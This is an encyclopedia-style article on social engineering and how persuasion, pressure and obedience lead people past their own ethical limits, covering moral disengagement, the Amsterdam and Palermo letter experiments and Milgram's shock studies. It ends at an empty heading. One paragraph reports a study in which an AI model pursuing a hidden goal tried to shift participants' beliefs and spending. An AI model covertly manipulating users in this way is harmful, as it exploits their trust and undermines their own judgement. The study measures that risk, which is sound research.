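# Social engineering and how persuasion gets people to break their own ethical limits

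## What it means to be persuaded past an ethical limit

Social engineering is the practice of getting people to give access, information or help that they should refuse, by manipulating people rather than machines. In computer security the term usually means fraud. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password, that can be used to attack a computer system. The practice is part of a wider subject that psychologists have studied in the laboratory since the 1960s, which is how people can be persuaded to do things they have said would be wrong. The persuader can use an order, an invented emergency, a milder name for the act or a small first request, and may now be an AI system.

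### A clerk and a caller

Suppose a bank clerk has signed a promise never to disclose a client's records to anyone except that client, and a man phones to ask for another person's record. Her promise is a stated ethical limit, meaning something a person says, or has formally promised, that they will not do because it is wrong. If his influence leads her to read him the record, that is an override, whether or not she notices that she has broken her promise. Calling it an override does not imply that the caller did wrong, since he may have had a good reason.

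Persuasion is the broadest term for what a social engineer does. It covers any communication meant to change what someone believes or does, including sound arguments. Some writers use it more narrowly. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuading someone as offering reasons that the person can think about and evaluate, which other authors call rational persuasion.

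Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. A caller who flatters the clerk until she stops asking questions is manipulating her. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief, as when the caller falsely tells her that the client has agreed to the disclosure. Susser and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation, though the victim of a lie may reason perfectly well. In their example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house lies that a mother is coming to visit, and cleaning is a sensible response to that news.

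Coercion is influence by force or threat, which removes acceptable alternatives. If the caller threatens to hurt the clerk's son, she can still reason, and the threat depends on her ability to do so, but she has no acceptable alternative to complying.

A pretext is an invented identity and situation that makes a request look legitimate, such as a man claiming to be from the fraud department and saying that a thief is emptying the account. A single lie about the client's consent is not enough to make a pretext. American law treats the method as a crime. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly obtains a customer's information by making a false statement to a bank employee faces up to five years in prison. The statute exempts a bank that is testing its own security procedures.

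Framing can persuade without a lie, by describing the same choice in words that bring different considerations to mind. For example, "disclosing a client's file" and "confirming a few details" can describe the same act. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a medical example. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Every request has to be worded somehow, but that does not excuse a persuader who chooses the wording to manipulate. The entry compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but a man is still wrong to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

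Suggestion gets a person to believe or do something without argument, by implying that it is already true or that the person already thinks or intends it. For example, a caller might tell a clerk, "You were just about to give me the address." The caller talks as though she had already agreed, without giving her a reason or a new description of what she is doing.

### Four routes to the same disclosure

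Suppose that she reads out the record. An observer sees one act, but any of four things may have happened.

Someone who has promised not to disclose a client's information may not see that her limit applies, because she believes that she is talking to the client or that confirming an address is not disclosing anything. She would be shocked to hear that she had broken her promise.

A clerk may see the ethical limit but think that someone else is responsible, because the caller has said that he is a director and will answer for the consequences. She can be very conscientious about the task itself, checking the spelling of the street name, while feeling no responsibility for what the caller does with the address.

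She may think the act is wrong but do it under pressure, because the man is angry, she is new, and she cannot bring herself to hang up. The pressure need not amount to coercion, since most people would accept the consequences of refusing.

Or she may change her mind about the limit, and by the end of the call think she should not have agreed to a rule that said "never."

These differences affect how to prevent the disclosure. Training in how to recognise a false identity would help a clerk who did not know what she was doing, but would do little for one who knowingly gave in. The routes can also blend over time. A clerk might yield to pressure on Monday and decide by Friday that the rule was silly.

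### The rival explanation

The caller may not have changed anything, though all four routes depend on his having done so. The clerk's promise may never have described what the clerk would actually do, in which case any polite request would have got the same disclosure without the caller's story.

Experiments on moral hypocrisy give this explanation some support. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues asked people to divide two tasks, one of them with a chance of a prize, between themselves and a stranger. They could choose outright or flip a coin in private. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019) report in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* that about half of Batson's participants chose the coin, and about 90% of those people gave themselves the better task. Dong and colleagues ran three online versions with 1,151 participants, in which one arithmetic task took five minutes and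 the other twenty. Among those who opted for a coin or an on-screen randomiser, 68%, 88% and 69% ended up with the short task, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even the lowest figure implies that more than a third of the people who should have had the long task took the short one.

The participants chose a fair procedure in front of the experimenter, then abandoned it when they were alone, without anyone persuading them to. But choosing to flip a coin is a weaker commitment than signing a promise, and fifteen minutes of arithmetic is a small stake.

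Research on honesty oaths suggests that explicit promises can make people behave more honestly. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online tax game for money. Players owed 35% of their earnings in tax but could under-report them without penalty (Young, 2025, *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*). Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath nearly halved evasion, and it named the exact act, reporting one's income from the task. Declarations such as "I am an honest person" made no difference.

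Other results are more mixed. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering a truth-telling oath cut the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average benefit, but also one study in which the oath made people more dishonest. These results only partly rule out the rival explanation, because a specific promise changes what some people do, but many others make the promise and cheat without anyone persuading them to.

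### Moral disengagement

The most widely used psychological account of how people get past their own standards comes from Albert Bandura of Stanford University. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), Bandura argued that people mostly keep to their standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. But this self-condemnation has to be activated, and a person can switch it off for a particular act while still holding the standard. He called the ways of doing this moral disengagement and listed eight, which change how a person sees the conduct, their own part in it, its effects, or its victim.

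| Mechanism | Bandura's example | What the clerk might think | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Soldiers see killing as a fight against ruthless oppressors | "This will stop a thief" | Changes her mind |
| Euphemistic labelling | Dead civilians become "collateral damage" | "I'm only confirming details" | Does not see the limit |
| Advantageous comparison | Supporters excuse a politician's lawbreaking by citing past rivals | "Other people here sell whole lists" | Changes her mind |
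| Displacement of responsibility | Nazi camp staff said that they were carrying out orders | "A director told me to" | Someone else is responsible |
| Diffusion of responsibility | A harmful job becomes many harmless-looking parts | "Three of us dealt with it" | Someone else is responsible |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | An arms dealer avoids learning what buyers do with his weapons | "One address can't hurt anyone" | Does not see the limit |
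| Dehumanisation | Greek torturers called their victims "worms" | "He's just an account number" | Does not see the limit |
| Attribution of blame | Attackers describe themselves as provoked | "He should have paid his debts" | Someone else is responsible |

The last column is an interpretation, and some mechanisms could fit a different route. Moral justification, for instance, may leave the clerk's general view of disclosure unchanged and persuade her only that this case is an exception. But none of the mechanisms fits the pressure route, because a clerk who gives way while thinking the act wrong still blames herself, and her discomfort is a sign that she has not disengaged, at least not yet.

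Bandura thought that people usually change gradually, as committing milder acts that they can just tolerate leads them to accept worse ones. He cites a prison guard whose job at executions was to strap the condemned man's legs to the chair. The guard explained that he was not the executioner, and he called the extra $35 per execution good money for "baby-sitting". At first he would think about the executions after he got home, but over 126 of them the work became "just another job".

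A story like this doesn't show whether the phrases came before the acts or after them. People who have done something wrong look for excuses, and a clerk who tells an investigator that a director ordered it may have thought of that only afterwards. Experiments provide better evidence. In one from 1975, Bandura and two colleagues let participants punish a group of problem-solvers with electric shocks, which the apparatus never delivered. The experimenters described the group in humane, neutral or animal terms, and had participants set the shocks either alone or jointly. Participants punished the dehumanised group more harshly, and most harshly of all when they also shared the responsibility. This is good evidence that dehumanisation and shared responsibility increase cruelty, but the experiment didn't test whether participants broke limits they had stated beforehand.

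### What a convincing test needs

To show that influence led people to break an ethical limit, a researcher has to record the limit beforehand, observe what they do, and compare their behavior with that of a group that nobody influenced.

Recording a person's ethical limit before the persuasion begins helps because people asked afterwards may misremember their principles or adjust them to excuse what they did. Observing their behavior matters because what people say they would do, or did, is a poor substitute for watching them. Psychologists have directly compared people's predictions about how they would behave with actual behavior.

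The comparison group is used to estimate how many clerks would have disclosed a record without hearing the fraud-department story. Suppose 100 clerks have all made the promise, and 30 of them disclose a record after hearing the story. Another 100 clerks made the same promise and received the same request without the story, and 10 of them disclose. The story then accounts for about 20 disclosures in 100, since the other 10 would probably have happened anyway. The clerks who hear the story should be chosen at random, so that the groups do not differ in some other way.

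The oath studies show that asking people to state a limit can itself change what they do, so both groups must state it in the same words. A third group that states nothing would show how much the asking alone changes behavior. The test can establish only that the influence worked, so to learn how it worked, the researcher has to find out what the clerks noticed and thought at the time.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) used roughly this design with 10,101 participants. People rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100, then either talked with an AI model that had a hidden goal or read information cards. Afterwards they rated their belief again and faced choices that included committing money. The study would fall short as a test of overrides because a belief about public policy or finance is not an ethical limit, and because the cards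 were also slanted towards one side. The comparison therefore shows what the AI model added to ordinary one-sided text.

### Good reasons and manipulation

Overriding an ethical limit is sometimes an improvement. Suppose the caller is a police officer who has found the client unconscious and needs a relative's number from the file. The clerk rings the station back, confirms who he is, decides that her promise should have contained an exception for emergencies, and gives him the number. The caller has persuaded her to do what her stated limit forbids, but he hasn't manipulated her, because he gave her true and relevant reasons and she checked them.

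Philosophers disagree about what separates this from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most of their answers into three groups.

On one view, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine. Taken literally, this definition excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation, because the target of a guilt trip is still thinking. Expanding it to cover all non-rational influence would include too much. The question "How would you feel if it were your record?" appeals to the Golden Rule and works largely through feelings, and it is hard to believe that every such appeal is manipulative.

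Susser and colleagues hold a related but more precise view. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which intentionally exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making without the person being aware of it. Nagging is hard to fit into this definition, because a parent knows exactly what a teenager who keeps asking for a new phone is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that apparent cases of open manipulation are usually failed attempts at covert manipulation, because people can take an influence into account once they notice it. That fits some guilt trips but not the teenager's nagging, since the teenager isn't trying to hide anything.

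The trickery account says that a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or excessive attention to something trivial. Iago does all this to Othello. The account has trouble with emotional blackmail. If the caller is the clerk's friend and truthfully tells her that he will end the friendship unless she helps, she has no false belief, and her distress is appropriate. Defenders of the account also disagree about who decides what is faulty. A caller who sincerely but wrongly believes that the client is in danger would count as a manipulator on some versions and not on others.

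On the pressure account, manipulation makes refusing more unpleasant but stops short of coercion. In the standard example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient takes it. The account fits the blackmailing friend well. It doesn't cover Iago, who doesn't need to press anyone, but most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Justified guilt is a harder problem. If the clerk were planning to sell records and a colleague made her feel ashamed of it, the colleague would be pressuring her, yet she ought to feel ashamed.

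Noggle has tried to explain trickery and pressure together by treating manipulation as influence that works through a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, as in trickery, or weakness of will, as in pressure, where people act against their own judgement of what is best. This account covers both the disclosure the clerk does not recognise and the one she makes while thinking it wrong. It is still disputed whether manipulative pressure always works through weakness of will. The European Union's AI Act instead focuses mainly on the resulting harm.

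Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The terrorist may have sworn never to talk, but getting her past that limit saves lives.

The clerk who changes her mind is the hardest to classify, because honest argument and manipulation can both change it. Checking whether she reasoned is not enough to tell which happened. A caller could make a valid argument using only true statements and still leave out the one fact that would have stopped her, such as the client's request that the bank not give this relative's number to anyone.

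## What people say they would refuse, and what they do

In several experiments, most people who read about an unethical request said they would refuse it, but most of those who actually received the request complied. This suggests that influence can get people past their ethical limits. It could also mean that people are bad at predicting what they will do, and that many never held the limit very firmly.

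### A letter to fellow students

The psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange published one of these experiments in 2012, with 149 students at the VU University in Amsterdam as participants. A stern, formally dressed experimenter met each student and asked for the names of a few fellow students. He then told an invented story about his research on sensory deprivation. In his story, he and an Italian colleague had kept six people in Rome in complete isolation, unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had refused because stopping would have invalidated the data.

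He now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive, and he admitted that this worried him. A university committee was still deciding whether to approve the study and wanted to hear from students who knew the details. He needed a statement persuading the friends the student had just named to take part. He would email it to them, and there might be similar paid work later.

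The experimenter left the student alone for three minutes to think, then led the way to a second room with a computer. The statement had to be enthusiastic, use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and leave out the harmful effects. He then left for seven minutes. The room also had a mailbox and a pile of committee forms, which students could use to report the study anonymously.

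The researchers described all this in detail to another 138 students and asked what they would do, and what the average student at their university would do.

| | What students did | What others predicted for themselves | What others predicted for the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported the study | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

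The top row slightly understates how many students wrote the letter. Nine of the 14 who reported the study had also written the letter, so 123 of the 149 students, or 83%, did what the experimenter asked.

The students complied under fairly light pressure. A student could leave without penalty by saying no once, the experimenter was out of the room when the student began writing, and the people at risk were the student's own friends. Psychiatrists had been just as wrong about what participants in Stanley Milgram's shock experiments would do, and nurses have misjudged how they would respond to a doctor's improper telephone order.

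The difference in reporting may have a simpler cause. Someone reading a description sees the committee forms listed as an option. The students who refused in the laboratory had usually decided in the first room, and the researchers thought they then paid little attention to the mailbox or the forms. Some may not have realised that they could do more than refuse.

Students who obeyed tended to say that it was expected of them or that it was the task. Those who refused talked about feeling responsible for their friends. This fits Bandura's concept of displacement of responsibility, though the students gave these explanations only afterwards.

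### The same request in Palermo

The Amsterdam forecasters were a separate sample, so they might have differed from the students in the laboratory. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 600 University of Palermo students to six groups of 100. The experimenter was more openly callous this time, planning to isolate people for 72 hours and saying that his career mattered more to him than a human being's safety. Only 21 of the 100 students who received the basic request refused to write the letter, whereas 86 of the 100 who only read about it said they would refuse.

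Because the students were randomly assigned, those who received the request would presumably have made much the same forecasts as those who read about it, so about 86 of them would have predicted that they would refuse. Even if all 21 who refused were among those 86, about 65 students wrote a letter they would have said they would not write.

The other four groups received the same request with something added. In one, two people working for the experimenter posed as participants, objected to the study and refused to write the letter. Of the 100 real participants in that group, 76 also refused. Hearing that earlier students had refused made little difference, with 26 refusals. When the letter also committed its writer to attending a series of long meetings, 59 refused. In the last group, students had just turned down a professor's request to help frame a colleague, and 42 then refused to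 write the letter.

These results suggest that some people refuse an unethical request to protect their time or to go along with the people beside them, rather than out of conviction. One student in the group with the extra meetings called the research valuable and refused only to avoid attending them. Another would have written the letter if the two confederates hadn't objected. Some people who comply are similarly going along with the experimenter.

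Bocchiaro and Zimbardo are cautious about their own comparison. Asking "What would you do?" may suggest to readers that something is wrong and that they ought to object. Psychologists call such hints about what the experimenter expects "demand characteristics". In the laboratory, the experimenter may have come across as a likeable person who needed a favour, so the forecasters and the participants may have been responding to what felt like different requests.

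### Asking strangers to lie

A favour is harder to refuse face to face, and the person asking may not realise how hard. In *Underestimating Our Influence over Others' Unethical Behavior and Decisions*, Bohns, Roghaniziad and Xu (2013) had students at the University of Waterloo in Canada ask strangers on campus to tell a small lie by signing a form that said the student had told them about a new course. The students explained that they were supposed to describe the course but really didn't want to. Each student needed three signatures.

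The students expected to have to ask 8.5 people on average, but they needed to ask only 4.4, so about two in three of the strangers signed. Of the 44 students in the analysis, 40 had underestimated how readily people would lie for them. Seven others had dropped out after reading the instructions. They had expected to need about 18 people each, so the full group was probably even more pessimistic than the 44 in the analysis.

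A false signature on a course form is a trivial lie, and a stranger might see it as helping a student out, so the second experiment used an act that was more clearly wrong. Another 23 students asked strangers to write the word "pickle", in pen, in what looked like a library book, saying it was for a prank on someone who knew their handwriting. On average, the students expected to ask 10.7 people to get three to agree, but they needed to ask only 4.7. Some strangers said they would not write in a library book, while others asked to use a pencil, worried about getting into trouble or called it vandalism.

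The request clearly caused the act, since hardly anyone would write "pickle" in a library book unprompted. It is less clear that the request led anyone to break their own ethical limits. The comments suggest that at least some people thought the act was wrong, but nobody had asked them beforehand whether they would deface a book.

Bohns and colleagues think people agree because refusing is awkward, and that the person asking overlooks this. Students who thought strangers would feel comfortable saying no expected to have to ask more people, which fits the explanation. The relationship was fairly strong for the lie but too weak to rule out chance for the library book. Both measures were also guesses by the same student, and the researchers did not measure how uncomfortable the strangers felt.

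In a more direct test of the idea, 171 people online read four situations, such as having a chance to read a colleague's private messages. Some imagined making the decision, and others imagined being the friend or co-worker beside the person deciding. Those making the decision expected to feel less comfortable doing the right thing when the other person suggested doing wrong. Their average rating fell from 5.65 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale. People in the friend's position didn't expect their suggestion to have much effect. This supports the awkwardness explanation, but it relies on people imagining how they would feel, which the Amsterdam forecasters seem to have done badly.

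Later work provides better evidence that requests are harder to refuse than people expect. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, asked people to hand over their unlocked phones so an experimenter could read their search histories. Of those asked, 92% agreed, but only 27% of a separate group said they would. The gap appeared again when experimenters asked to search people's bags. It also persisted when the researchers rewarded accurate predictions, so it can't be explained only by people giving flattering answers when they have no incentive to be accurate. Letting someone search your phone isn't unethical, though, so the result concerns compliance with requests in general.

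In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) studied requests in which the person asking also supplied a phrase for declining. This made people feel freer in their decision, as one would expect if part of the difficulty is finding a polite way to say no.

### Money against another person's pain

People can act differently from how they say they would even when nobody asks them for anything, so awkwardness can't be the whole explanation. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people in Cambridge £20 and told them that another volunteer would receive 20 electric shocks. For each shock, participants could spend part of a pound to weaken it or the full pound to cancel it. At the end, a random multiplier could increase the money they had kept to as much as £200.

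The experimenters took care to make this believable. Participants met the other volunteer, who was a confederate, and felt a mild shock themselves. They then watched a prerecorded video, which they believed was live, of the volunteer's hand reacting to each shock. The analysis left out four people who seriously doubted the set-up.

All 20 participants kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. A separate group of 26 read a short description and said what they would do. Only 7% of them said they would keep any money, and the average was £1.53. In a survey of 88 other people, 74% had predicted that people would keep less when the money and the pain were real.

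Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it and let the other person be shocked. The reported average and spread are almost exactly what would result if two people kept the full £20 and 24 kept nothing. People in the laboratory made 20 separate choices and could compromise on each one. They spent an average of £7.48 to reduce a stranger's pain, which was much less than the readers said they would spend but showed that they still cared about the harm.

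FeldmanHall and colleagues then gradually made the imaginary version more like the real one. In the closest version, 15 people met the volunteer, felt the sample shock and made all 20 choices, but knew the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money. This casts doubt on the idea that real money corrupted people who would otherwise have been generous. But keeping imaginary money also hurt nobody, so the lack of a victim may have offset the lack of temptation.

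The result suggests that a short description is a poor way to find out how someone will choose. A person answering one abstract question can apply a rule such as "don't hurt people for money", but when the same person faces 20 small decisions, they have to work out each time how much pain is worth how many pence.

### When people behave better than they predict

People can also underestimate how honest they will be. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould gave one group a chance to cheat on a maths task and asked another to predict how much they would cheat in the same situation. The first group cheated less than the second predicted. They were also more physically aroused than the second group, as measured by sweating and heart activity, and this statistically accounted for the difference. The researchers concluded that people predicting their own behaviour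 fail to anticipate the emotions that would hold them back.

Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, summarises two follow-up experiments by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad, with 1,839 people in Canada and 1,381 in the United States. The maths task gave the same result in both countries, with a substantial gap of about 0.7 of a standard deviation, but a different test of dishonesty showed almost no gap. People are also too pessimistic about strangers. *Beliefs versus Reality* combined results from 8,127 people and found that they overestimated the share of others who would lie for gain by an average of 14 percentage points.

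These opposite errors may arise because nobody asks the person taking a maths test to cheat. People may be more honest than they expect when left alone, and may fall short of their forecasts mainly when someone asks them to do wrong. The shock experiment doesn't fit this explanation, because people there kept far more than others had said they would, even though nobody urged them to. The type of temptation and the way researchers ask for the forecast probably matter too.

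### Separating a bad forecast from a broken limit

People who say "I would refuse" may only be predicting what they would do, as a student guesses how long an essay will take, rather than stating an ethical limit. Most forecasters in Palermo gave moral reasons, so they weren't just guessing. But before the students who wrote the letters met the experimenter, nobody asked them what they thought of such an act.

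A student who wrote the letter may have thought it was wrong but given in, which would be an override. Another may have seen little wrong with it, and would have predicted refusing only because decent people are supposed to say that. A third may have reasoned that a university committee was reviewing the study and would stop anything dangerous. That is a fairly good reason not to worry about the research, but it doesn't excuse hiding the risks from friends.

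To tell these students apart, researchers would have to question the same people they later test. Several weeks before the test, students could rate how wrong various acts are, including "persuading a friend to join a risky study without mentioning the risks", and say separately whether they would do each one. The researchers would then offer all of them the same small payment to write the letter. The experimenter would ask a randomly chosen half directly, and the others would find the offer on a notice they could ignore.

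The comparison matters most for the students who had called the act seriously wrong. If many more of them wrote the letter when the experimenter asked than in response to the notice, his request would have led them to break a limit they had stated. If the rates were the same, their stated limit would have been a poor guide to their behavior even without pressure.

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Dries Bostyn and colleagues made 794 people choose between letting two volunteers receive a painful shock and redirecting it to a third. The same people had answered imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier, Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. The paper reports that their answers moderately predicted their real choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "very modest". In an earlier experiment with mice, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, such answers did not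 predict behavior at all.

When the 794 participants faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. So people can act differently from before because of a moral reason they hadn't considered. But nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade the participants, and thoughtful people disagree about the right choice, so we can't tell from these results how often influence gets people to break their own limits. The Palermo experiment still appears to be the closest repeat of the letter experiment, but no one in it was questioned twice.

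## Milgram's shock experiments: orders from an authority

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. In the first version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest shock on the machine. The experiments became the standard evidence that ordinary people will hurt someone on an authority's instructions, even when they think it is wrong. The numbers are well established, but psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed, and recordings of the sessions cast doubt on several of the explanations.

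### The procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version, which used 40 men aged 20 to 50 from in and around New Haven. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers. They had answered a newspaper advertisement or a letter and thought they were joining a study of memory. Each received $4.50 for coming and could keep it whatever happened after he arrived.

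Each man met a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who posed as another volunteer but was working with the experimenter. The experimenter was played by a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, who told the two men that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning. The men then drew slips of paper, supposedly to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always got that role but believed he had been just as likely to become the learner.

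The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage. The participant sat down at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The labels ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The participant received a real 45-volt shock, but the machine never delivered any to the learner.

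The participant read out pairs of words and then tested whether the learner remembered them. After each wrong answer, the participant had to announce the voltage and give a shock, moving up one switch every time. The learner gave about three wrong answers for each right one.

In this first version the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told participants to treat silence as a wrong answer. In most later versions the learner also spoke. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that he grunted at 75 volts, complained loudly at 120 and demanded to be released at 150. At 285 volts he screamed in agony, and soon afterwards he made no sound.

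When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted phrases, or prods, always in the same order:

1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the participant still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. The experimenter made no threats, and participants lost nothing by leaving. Milgram's method therefore combined a pretext with social pressure, without coercion.

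### How far people went

Milgram described the experiment to 14 Yale psychology students and asked how many of 100 Americans would go to 450 volts. The highest estimate was three. Psychiatrists predicted that most people would stop by 150 volts and that about one in a thousand would reach 450. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) reports that most people asked to predict their own behaviour expected to stop by 135 volts, and none expected to pass 300.

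None of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts. Five stopped there, after the learner first pounded on the wall, and nine more stopped between 315 and 375 volts. The other 26 went to 450. In a version where the learner's protests were spoken, 25 of 40 went that far.

Many participants were in obvious distress. They sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the first 40 had fits of nervous laughter. They rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale.

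Milgram took participants' distress and protests as signs that they were acting against their own values. But he hadn't asked them beforehand what they would refuse to do, so most of them stated no limit to compare with their behaviour.

Some participants stated a limit during the session. A man Milgram calls Fred Prozi, about 50 and unemployed, said at 180 volts that he was not going to kill the learner. At 270 volts he said, "I'm not going to give him 450 volts." He later broke that limit, giving the 450-volt shock repeatedly while asking whether the learner might be dead.

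### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most with 40 people and some with 20. In *Meta-Milgram*, Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results against the original handwritten data sheets and combined 21 of the versions. (Alexander Haslam, who co-wrote *Shock Treatment*, is a different person.) Across these versions, 323 of 740 people, or 43.6%, went to 450 volts. The table shows the version with spoken protests alongside some that gave very different results.

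| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, protesting aloud | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves and is available only by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
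| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Participant reads the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

Milgram wrote that in the version with two experimenters, nobody gave a shock beyond the point where the experimenters disagreed. That part of the session ended at 150 volts, so Nick Haslam and colleagues' figure counts a second part, in which four people went to the end.

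People obeyed less when the victim was closer or the experimenter was further away. Two rebellious colleagues reduced obedience even more, much as the objecting confederates did in the Palermo letter experiment.

The version in which participants chose the voltage themselves was the closest Milgram came to a control group. Their average shock was below 60 volts, and 38 of the 40 never went past 150. This is strong evidence against the idea that the experiment just gave cruel people an excuse. It also suggests that the instructions accounted for nearly all of the obedience in the version with spoken protests. Milgram ran the versions one after another over nine months and didn't assign people to them at random, but the number who gave the maximum shock fell from 25 to 1, which is too large a drop to be explained by a different mix of volunteers.

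Smaller differences between versions are less reliable. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people obeyed, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. Nick Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting once they had allowed for the other differences between versions, although textbooks often cite the Bridgeport result as evidence that the university's prestige mattered. Instructions from someone in charge to raise the voltage did matter a great deal. In the three versions without such instructions, 12% of participants went to the end, compared with 49% in the rest.

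### The agentic state

Milgram argued that an obedient person comes to see himself as an instrument that carries out someone else's wishes, and so no longer feels responsible for what he does. He called this the agentic state. People in this state still have a conscience, but they apply it to doing the job well for the person in charge. The bank clerk who leaves responsibility to a director would be in much the same state.

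Some of the transcripts fit this well. Prozi asked who would take responsibility if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi replied "All right" and read out the next question. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, also said that she didn't want to be responsible. The experimenter told her she had no other choice, but didn't offer to take responsibility, and she refused to go on. Prozi seems to have needed to hand over responsibility, but two cases can't settle the matter, especially as Brandt was calm and firm throughout.

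Evidence from larger numbers of participants gives weaker support to the theory of the agentic state. After the session, participants divided responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that obedient participants assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves. Those who had disobeyed held themselves mainly responsible. Grzyb and Dolinski still defend the theory, arguing that people may blame themselves more after the session than during it. That is possible, but the theory still lacks support from Milgram's only direct measure of responsibility.

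Participants also kept paying attention to the learner, which we would not expect if they cared only about serving the experimenter. They were most likely to quit when he protested most strongly, particularly when he first demanded to be released, at 150 volts. A complete explanation has to cover the people who refused as well as those who obeyed.

Grzyb and Dolinski also describe a simpler account by Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler, in which people kept going because they dreaded a confrontation with the experimenter. Künstler found that an average of 11% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without a direct clash, compared with 55% where they couldn't. In this account, many participants thought the act was wrong but gave way under pressure. Milgram had also written that a participant feared he would seem "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if he broke off. Fear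 of confrontation would explain why the experimenter had so little power when he was absent. It also resembles the awkwardness that Bohns and colleagues think makes people agree to tell small lies for strangers.

### Small steps up the scale

The first switch gave a supposed shock of 15 volts, which hardly anyone would think worth refusing. Each later shock was only slightly stronger than the one before. Someone who has just given 285 volts has no obvious reason to object to 300, and objecting would mean admitting that the last few shocks were wrong too. The foot-in-the-door technique, in which a persuader gets someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one, relies on a similar effect.

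Raising the voltage in small steps was not enough by itself to get most participants to the highest shock. In one version, two confederates posing as fellow teachers proposed a higher shock each time, but the participant could hold the voltage down by naming a lower one. Only 7 of 40 participants went to the end, although the scale was the same.

It is harder to tell whether the steps were necessary. None of the 23 versions began with a dangerous shock, so Milgram never learned how many people would have given 450 volts if he had asked for it at the start. In the first version, nine of the 14 men who quit did so at 300 or 315 volts, the two points at which the learner pounded on the wall. Because the voltage rose in equal steps, the pounding was the natural place to stop. The gradual scale therefore probably helped carry people past the point where they would otherwise have refused, though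 nobody can say how much it helped.

### Helping the cause of science

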